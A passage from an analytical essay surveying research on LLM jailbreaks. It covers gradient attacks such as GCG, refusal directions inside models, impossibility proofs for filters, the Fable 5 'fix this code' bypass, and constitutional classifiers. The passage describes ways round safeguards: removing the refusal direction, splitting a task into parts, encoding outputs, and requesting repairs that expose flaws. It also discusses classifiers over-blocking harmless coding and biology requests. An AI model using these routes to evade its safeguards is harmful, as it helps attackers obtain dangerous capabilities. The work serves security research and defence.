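| Black-box | Other agents | Messages that agents send to each other |
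| White-box | Gradient | The model's own gradients, which guide changes to the input |
| White-box | Search | Many candidate inputs, of which the attacker keeps the best |
| White-box | Internal representations | The activity inside the model that is linked to refusing |

The families differ greatly in size. Most entries manipulate the user's request, while the survey discusses only one attack aimed mainly at memory. Many of the white-box attacks descend from one method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appeared in 2023. GCG uses gradients, much as attacks on image classifiers do, to find a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request when added to it. At least six later entries have GCG in their names. They speed up the search, change its starting point or train another model to produce the strings, but they are variants because they exploit the same flaw.

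Entries can also go out of date. When Mia and colleagues tried nine attacks on a Llama model from 2024, GCG failed on all 50 requests, while the most successful attack worked on 76% of them.

The newer families of attacks can cause harm that the older tests miss. In one experiment, an attack on an agent's planning raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, while the share of harmful final answers fell from 13% to 12%. A test that checked only the final answers would not have detected the change in the plans.

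### Two proposed causes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in this training.

Two causes of jailbreaks are competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. In the first, an attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing it would conflict with something else the model has learned to do, such as following instructions about the style of an answer. The second arises because pretraining covers far more than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without recognising that it should refuse.

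Wei and colleagues built new attacks from these two ideas. They tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the strongest models of the time. The methods included some controls and some jailbreaks already popular online. The main test used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and the researchers labelled the answers by hand. The best method for each model worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 84% of those to Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model.

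The controls are better evidence for the theory than the success rates. One attack imposed rules on the answer that made refusing hard, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 8 of the 32 requests. When the researchers reversed the rules, GPT-4 gave none, so a longer or stranger prompt was not enough by itself. But the researchers could not look inside either model, so they describe their confirmation as indirect.

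Anthropic had apparently patched Claude v1.3 against one kind of attack by training it to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack in the tests failed on it, and it even refused a harmless request presented in the same way, but other kinds of attack still worked.

### Did the theory predict anything?

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would have more weaknesses, because safety training might not cover each new ability. GPT-4 already had one such weakness. It could understand requests written in a common text encoding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not, and it gave harmful answers to about a third of them.

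Someone who took the theory seriously in 2023 would have expected each new ability to bring new jailbreaks, and many later families fit this forecast. Researchers found jailbreaks that used ciphers, rarer languages, pictures made of text characters and very long prompts. Once models began to reason at length before answering, researchers found jailbreaks that exploited the reasoning.

However, Wei and colleagues' theory was much less specific than Canella and colleagues' classification of speculative-execution attacks, which led to predictions that sometimes failed. It is hard to think of a jailbreak that would have counted against the theory, because one with an unusual input can be attributed to mismatched generalisation and one with an ordinary input to competing objectives. Developers also could not use the theory to predict which ability would cause trouble next.

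*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) later sorted known attacks by these two causes but had to add two more groups. One is lack of robustness, which covers areas where safety training has too few examples to withstand small changes to the input. The other is for attacks that combine causes. Lack of robustness is hard to separate from mismatched generalisation, since both come from gaps in the training data and differ mainly in how complete the gap is. The two original causes therefore covered many of the later attacks and predicted their general character, but they were not a complete list.

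These explanations also don't amount to a specification. Su and Wassermann's definition of SQL injection led directly to a program that could check for it, but "the model's objectives compete" describes how training goes wrong and contains no rule a program could enforce. Wei and colleagues thought a full solution to competing objectives might require developers to build human values into pretraining. They also argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can't recognise a harmful message it can't decode.

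### What refusal looks like inside a model

Researchers can look for a shared cause more directly in models whose weights are public. As a model processes text, each layer represents every piece of it as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers call a consistent difference between two sets of activations a direction, and they can strengthen or remove it while the model runs.

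Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. They compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and selected one direction that separated the two. When they removed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused even harmless requests, and one response described yoga as potentially dangerous. They also found that strings of the kind GCG produces suppress this direction.

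A single direction doesn't fully explain refusal, even in the paper's own results. On another set of requests, the smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 80% of the time with the direction removed, but only 23% of the time when it also had its developer's default instructions.

If all jailbreaks affect the same mechanism, a defence against one kind should stop others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 25 types of jailbreak and four models. For each effective type, they measured the average change it caused in the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other jailbreaks that had worked. The average success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less, often to almost zero. Subtracting a random change of the same size left it at 57–71%. The effect also carried over between jailbreaks based on competing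 objectives and those based on mismatched generalisation.

A change that made the models more likely to refuse everything could produce the same result, and there is some reason to suspect this. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined several kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, tasks the model could not do and questions that lacked necessary information. The 11 directions they found were clearly different, with typical pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

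Removing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues concluded that refusals share a common core but also have specialised parts.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that jailbreaks differ from one another. Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed on each of five models. For methods included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was more than 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. For a method left out of the training data, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues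 took this as evidence that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms.

But a probe may fail on a new method because it learned to recognise the style of the old ones, so the failure doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. The results are fairly consistent if jailbreaks affect the same refusal mechanism in different ways. Kirch and colleagues measured signs in the prompt that predict success, which would vary between jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues tested what restores a refusal, which would depend on the shared mechanism.

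### Why one jailbreak works on several models

Jailbreaks sometimes work on models that their designers never tested them on, which also suggests a common cause. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from each of 20 open models. Another model scored the responses from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. The average of the ten scores measured a jailbreak's strength, and the highest score measured its success.

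The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent text, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, its "neighbours". If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour pairs for the two models, their similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If two models share 60 of every 100 neighbours, m is 60/140, or about 0.43. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer.

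Similar models often share training data, which could also have explained this correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike and checked whether transfer improved. In three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, m rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator then worked better on the original in all three pairs, although the imitator's training included none of the original's answers to harmful requests.

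The researchers concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and don't succeed merely because safety training fails to generalise. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Two models that represent text similarly and have equally narrow safety training would probably fail on the same inputs, so similar representations could explain why models share failures without explaining what causes those failures.

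Even fully understanding the refusal mechanism might not lead to a lasting fix. Unlike a database handling a parameterised query, a language model computes its tendency to refuse from the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence the mechanism meant to stop the attack.

### Why attacks outnumber defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, thinks the way researchers earn recognition also keeps the catalogue growing. He examined 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers on AI security and privacy in general, which are surveys that organise an established research area. Together they cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper. He also examined 21 other surveys, and the average ratio in the 15 that allowed a comparison was 2.15.

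The ratio in the 16 papers depends heavily on where the cited work appeared:

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

Zhang's main explanation is that the two kinds of paper need different evidence. A researcher can show that a system is vulnerable with one input that breaks it, but to show that a defence works, they have to argue that no input allowed by the threat model will break it. If a defence has a 95% chance of surviving each serious attempt to break it, its chance of surviving 20 independent attempts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and anyone who breaks it has a result to publish.

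Attackers get a new target whenever a company releases a model, and they can choose favourable conditions. Defenders must protect many models without making them slow or unhelpful. Companies may keep their best defences private, so the published record probably makes defence look weaker than it is.

The difference in evidence can't be the whole explanation, because it exists at every conference, yet four leading AI conferences had more defence papers than attack papers in Zhang's sample. Reviewers' tastes in each community probably matter too.

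The overall ratio also depends a lot on which topics happened to have a survey. One of the 16 papers, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the total was 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the paper on black-box attacks lowers this to 1.10, and leaving out the one on certified robustness instead raises it to 1.92.

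There is even less evidence for language models. The four surveys in Zhang's sample range from 0.81 to 5.13 attacks per defence. Together they cite 156 attacks and 86 defences, a ratio of 1.8 to 1, which is also the ratio among the methods that Mia and colleagues kept. But a paper on jailbreak safeguards cites more defences (58) than attacks (35), as one would expect from its subject.

Zhang acknowledges that he counted what surveys cite, not everything researchers publish, and he doesn't claim that the two numbers should be equal. He considers the objection that a young field needs to understand its threats before it can defend against them, but finds it less convincing for areas that researchers have studied for years. Another objection is that the shortage is of usable defences rather than of papers. The many papers on defending image classifiers, for example, have not solved the problem.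 Rewarding defence papers by number could easily produce more papers without producing defences people can use.

### Rando's case against another jailbreak paper

In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, Rando objected to the content of jailbreak papers more than to their number. He wrote that jailbreaks had become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", referring to the contest in which research teams competed for the highest score on a fixed set of photographs. He thought too many papers took a known weakness and raised the success rate by a few points. As evidence that these gains matter little, he noted that researchers still test models with the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors.

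He contrasted this with research on buffer overflows. "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" explained the basic exploit in 1996. The valuable work after that introduced new ways to exploit memory errors or new defences, and researchers did not need hundreds of papers each demonstrating another overflow. Return-oriented programming, for example, showed that blocking injected code was not enough.

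The comparison is accurate for academic papers but leaves out the rest of the catalogue. People kept reporting thousands of ordinary overflows, and repetitive records like these later helped Google decide how to make Android safer. A paper that reports a slightly higher success rate for a known jailbreak is seldom useful in this way.

Rando proposed that a worthwhile jailbreak paper should reveal a vulnerability in a model or defence that someone claims is robust, not repeat a known weakness with a new fictional scenario or encoding. It could also explore new threat models as companies release new kinds of system. He saw little value in altering a jailbreak slightly to get past a patch, since researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

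By this test, the first GCG paper was worth writing, but most of its follow-ups were not. The early attacks on agents' tools and memory would pass. The papers that broke published defences for image classifiers would also pass, despite using few new techniques, because they showed that specific claims of robustness were false.

There is good evidence that many reported gains are unreliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% for their method and 31% for GCG on the same model. But they gave their method 392 responses per request and judged the most promising one, while they judged GCG on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful is 1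 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses unusually varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best had scored 88% and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and some of the requests were hardly harmful. Still, a paper that reports a five-point gain should at least show that its method beats repeating the plain request.

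An automatic judge can also create a false difference between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% for both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

### Replies to Rando

Some of Rando's colleagues replied that even incremental work is valuable, because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought newcomers could learn as much from more promising problems. Others pointed out that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers would have to apply the test too.

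Collecting variants could also help developers train defences. This supports collecting new strategies more than publishing small changes to old ones, because a language model can generate those changes, as one did in the rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues.

The most serious reply is that the field may already be succeeding, since AI systems have become harder to jailbreak. Rando agreed that they had become more robust in practice, but he attributed most of the improvement to closed products with many components, which attackers can't inspect. This protects users, but he wrote that every system had still been broken in some way, and that growing secrecy made it harder for researchers to tell how much of the underlying problem anyone had solved.

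## Whether a forbidden output can be defined

Researchers would have to agree on what counts as a harmful output before they could measure how much of the jailbreak problem anyone has solved. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no agreed definition exists, and that this makes language models harder to secure than image classifiers. Their colleagues Carlini and Tramèr had broken many published image defences, so they knew how little progress researchers had made on the easier problem.

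### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

A computer can check whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded, because success means that the change to the image is small and the label is wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, and there is no formal test for harm. Early studies searched the answer for particular phrases, and later ones usually use another language model to judge it.

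This part of the argument holds up well. Two people who read the same policy can easily disagree about whether it forbids a new answer, sometimes over facts rather than values. For example, Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

Their next point is that nothing limits the input, but this does not by itself prevent a definition. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and an attacker who has the model's weights can also retrain it. An SQL injection attacker can also type anything, and Su and Wassermann's definition covers all of it because it examines the resulting command. Image attacks needed a limit because changing a picture can change its correct label, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. Bomb-making instructions, by contrast, are dangerous whatever prompt produced them.

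The missing limit is a bigger problem for proofs and searches. Certified image defences guarantee that the classifier's answer won't change only within a stated distance of the original picture, and prompts have no obvious equivalent of that distance. Gradients are also less useful for text, because an attacker has to swap whole tokens rather than make tiny adjustments. Rando and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which people found better jailbreaks than programs did. That finding is the part of their argument most likely to be out of date, because AI agents have since become far more capable.

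Using models as judges causes a different problem. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 90 of them. If a developer uses the same judge as an output filter, the filter will block those 90. The defence will then get a perfect score from that judge, even though ten harmful answers still get through.

### "Never produce this"

Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections to their position, including that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. A classifier has to output "guacamole" for images of guacamole and never for images of cats, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context.

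This is an advantage because a chatbot can always give a safe answer by refusing. A chatbot that refused everything would be perfectly safe, so the difficulty is keeping it useful. The developer can also choose which mistakes the chatbot makes by having it refuse doubtful requests.

Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that a user can ask for it in harmless-looking pieces. They also doubt that developers can solve the problem by detecting harmful activity inside the model, since attackers defeated similar detectors for images. The first reply is stronger, because the second relies on an analogy with images, and a detector for a few kinds of output might be easier to build.

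They also accept, as Rando did in his essay, that newer models are harder to attack, but they think this is much truer of average attacks than of the worst ones.

### What the impossibility results assume

Other researchers have tried to prove that some defences can never work. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with Rice's theorem, which is more general than Cohen's proof about viruses. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour belongs to a chosen set, unless the set includes all possible behaviours or none. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a program a model has written is malware.

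Their next result is that a filter that checks only the output has to block everything or nothing if the model can apply any code the user describes. If a text is forbidden, an encrypted copy should be forbidden too when the reader has the key, and any innocent sentence might be such a copy.

The proof is valid, but it allows codes that give the user no new information. A user might own a codebook in which "good morning" stands for an entire forbidden document. When the model writes "good morning", the output counts as forbidden, although the user already had the document. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the output in advance. Ordinary encryption works this way, so a filter that reads only outputs is still weak in practice.

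They also show that a user can split a forbidden task into permitted parts. They compare this to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent. A filter that judges each answer separately may pass every part. But the user has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the results. For example, a user could assemble any forbidden text from single letters printed by a chatbot, but would learn nothing from the chatbot by doing so.

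Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore define harm by what the attacker learns. Take a question whose answer the attacker should not have. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability after talking to the model. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, this gives:

- From 25% to 90%: 0.9 × log 3.6 ≈ 1.15
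- From 90% to 90%: 0
- From 0.1% to 0.9%: 0.009 × log 9 ≈ 0.02

The measure can cover many answers together, so splitting the task doesn't hide the harm. Repeating text that the attacker supplied scores zero. In tests, splitting questions usually leaked more than a standard jailbreak did. Any defence that caps the expected leakage provably makes the model less useful, since honest users often want the same information.

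This is about the closest anyone has come to a specification, but a developer would find it hard to enforce. It requires a list of forbidden questions with their correct answers, and an estimate of what each attacker already knows. The researchers had both because they used multiple-choice questions and another language model as the attacker.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model itself instead of a filter. They treat it as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

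P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. Every sentence in the prompt that is typical of the ill-behaved part shifts weight towards it. If β measures how strongly an average sentence does this, an attacker can bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved part's with a prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β sentences

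Wolf and colleagues suggest, based on experiments on Llama models, that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 18, the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of about 1 in 66 million. With β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives (18 + 4.6 + 1.4) / 10 = 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved part a million times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences.

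A Llama 2 chat model changed its behaviour after roughly as many sentences as Wolf and colleagues predicted, but they tested it on traits such as agreeableness, which are much milder than giving weapons instructions. They also could not extract the ill-behaved part from the model, so they trained a separate model to stand in for it. Their theorem assumes that every sentence has a true score for good behaviour, which Rando and colleagues say nobody can provide. So even a perfect definition of harm would not make a model safe if training only made the bad behaviour rare.

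Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they guard. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The usual puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Whoever made the puzzle knows two primes whose product is n, which allows a short cut:

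1. Let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33. The solver squares ten times and ends with 16.
2. The maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
3. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 20, which is 4.
4. Since 2⁴ = 16, the maker has the answer almost at once.

Real puzzles use enormous numbers, so the shortcut saves a lot of time. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carries out the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

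This works only because Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for such puzzles. They admit its behaviour is contrived, but point out that contrived flaws have become real ones. In 2016 a thief stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical. This is a good reason to be careful with a model from an untrusted developer, but weak evidence about a model that nobody built to solve hidden puzzles.

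They also prove a result about output filters that holds even for filters more powerful than the model. For this result, they construct both the model and the definition of harm. They conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, but this claim is broader than the theorems support, because the theorems show only that some models defeat such filters.

| Result | Main assumptions | Defences it leaves open |
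|---|---|---|
| No perfect malware filter (Glukhov and colleagues, 2023) | Programs have unlimited memory, and the filter may never be wrong | A filter that sometimes blocks harmless programs |
| Coded outputs (the same paper) | The model can apply any code, and the filter sees only outputs | Checking the user's instructions too, or allowing only pre-approved answers |
| Split tasks (the same paper) | The user can divide the task, and the filter sees each part alone | Monitoring users across conversations, or restricting access |
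| Rare behaviours (Wolf and colleagues) | The ill-behaved part is distinct and keeps some weight | Removing the behaviour completely, limiting prompt length, or controlling the model's internal activity |
| Prompt filters (Ball and colleagues) | A specially built model, and a much faster filter | A filter as capable as the model, or one that can read its internal activity |
| Output filters (the same paper) | A specially built model and definition of harm | Filters for harms that are easy to recognise |

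Some of these workarounds have major drawbacks. A chatbot limited to pre-approved answers would be a large lookup table. A model can't reveal knowledge it never had, but removing knowledge about biological weapons while keeping the rest of biology is difficult.

The results also concern guarantees, so a defence without one may still stop most attackers.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a disagreement over one request contributed to the temporary withdrawal of two leading AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos was available only to approved partners. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check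 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, to assess the report. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her.

In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues". They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. With several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts for testing the patches.

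Kahn (2026) explains in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker with a copy of someone else's code could ask for a repair and learn where the flaw was. Testing a patch can reveal even more, because the obvious test is to try the attack. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris did not consider any of this a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

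Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened before the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports a post by David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who said that the government had warned Anthropic and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

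Politics may also have influenced the order. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had angered the White House. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive. The order is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

There is better evidence that it was minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models, some of them from competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report.

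The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders, and later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

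### Why the same request can be allowed and forbidden

After the dispute, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, or finding a flaw that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
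| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a simple or already identified flaw | Allow |

A request to fix code can belong in any of the last three rows. The request is benign if the code contains a simple mistake, but if the flaw is one that only a top expert would notice, the repair reveals something Anthropic wants to keep from attackers. Until the model has done the work, the user may not know which case applies, and the classifier may be unable to distinguish them.

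Whether an output should be forbidden can also depend on who asks for it. For high-risk work, Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful use by who is doing it and with what authorisation. The request may not show either. Suppose 999 defenders and one attacker send the same file with the same request. A filter that has only the request to go on must treat them all alike, so it either refuses the defenders or helps the attacker. Proving this limit requires no cryptography, and a more intelligent filter would face it too.

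Whether an output should be forbidden can even depend on the date. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based first on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe just before the flaw became public, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

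Like the leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues, the scale gives a score of zero to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what an attacker already has. For other jailbreaks, the score also depends on how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily attackers could obtain it. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent, but it would be unstable as a rule for a model to follow, because a competitor could change what is forbidden by releasing a better product.

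### Narrower rules

A developer could list a few outputs that a model must never produce, such as instructions for making particular weapons, instead of trying to define "harmful". Experts would probably agree more often about whether an answer broke such a rule, and few honest users would need the forbidden material. Rando and colleagues recommend carefully limited problems for scientific work, as long as researchers admit the limits. They mention, for example, studying only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length.

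The first drawback of a list of forbidden outputs is that it leaves out other harms. A model that never explained how to make a nerve agent could still help with fraud, harassment or a weapon nobody had thought to include. A perfect score would not protect against anything outside the list, just as an image classifier that withstands every small change to an image may still fail on other changes.

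It is also hard to say exactly what each item on the list covers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A rule against helping people produce dangerous pathogens or toxins could therefore block medical research, but a rule limited to finished weapons would allow many of the steps towards making one.

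Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Many of these requests were ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results, so defining the forbidden area more carefully can prevent many unnecessary blocks. The hard cases remain unsettled, and Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful requests but does not give a rate, so the update's effect on safety is unclear.

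A developer can make a rule exact by banning particular words or strings instead of meanings. A program can enforce such a rule perfectly, but the user can ask for the same content paraphrased or encoded.

Another option is to restrict who can use the model. Anthropic already limits Mythos to approved organisations, and Glukhov and colleagues recommended access controls in 2023. The US military's rules for secret documents similarly specified who could read a document, without trying to predict what the reader would do with it. An attacker can't gain approval by rewording a prompt, so this kind of rule has the point of enforcement that content filters lack. But it doesn't stop an approved user from misusing the model, and a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have no organisation to apply through.

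## Safeguards that judge content, and how their strength is measured

Most chatbots are open to anyone with an account, so their developers can't rely on access rules alone and also screen prompts and answers with classifiers. A classifier that judges content doesn't have to recognise a particular jailbreak. If it detects that an answer explains how to purify a nerve agent, it can block that answer whatever prompt produced it. Such a classifier covers far more attacks than a patch does, but it is still a mitigation, because an attacker may find wording that it gets wrong.

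### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's version is the best documented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which spares the developer from having to define harm in general. They start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted topics in plain English. In the chemistry example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The training data come from these rules:

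1. A language model without safety training writes questions on every topic in the list, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and combine it with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones.
4. The developer adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifier learns to leave it alone.

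The catalogue of jailbreaks is still useful here as raw material. The written rules determine what the classifier blocks, whereas observed jailbreaks did so in the rapid-response experiment. To cover a new danger, the developer adds a rule and generates new data.

The 2025 system had two classifiers, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked the model's answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore read answers as they appeared, without waiting for a check at the end.

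### What 3,000 hours of attacks tested

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a field. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answer from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions that met this standard.

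This result and the system's low running costs are often mentioned together, but they belong to different versions:

| | Prototype that people attacked | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | At least 3,000 hours of paid attempts | Automated set of jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to under 5% |
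| Refusals | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Extra computing for the later version | Not applicable | 23.7% |

The test showed only that strong protection was possible in a chatbot that refused 44% of its traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the wider set of topics. That version wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had attacked it directly.

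Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to The Decoder (2025), four people passed every level in about 3,700 hours of attempts, and one universal jailbreak emerged. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also reports one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

The reason for focusing on universal jailbreaks is that a long task requires many answers. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, which was the best participant's rate. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can expect an answer at every step. Sharma and colleagues present a slightly more generous version of this calculation as an illustration. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally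 hard, and a real attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere.

Many of the more successful participants exploited the grading more than they bypassed the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that scored points because they were so long.

### Checking the question and answer together

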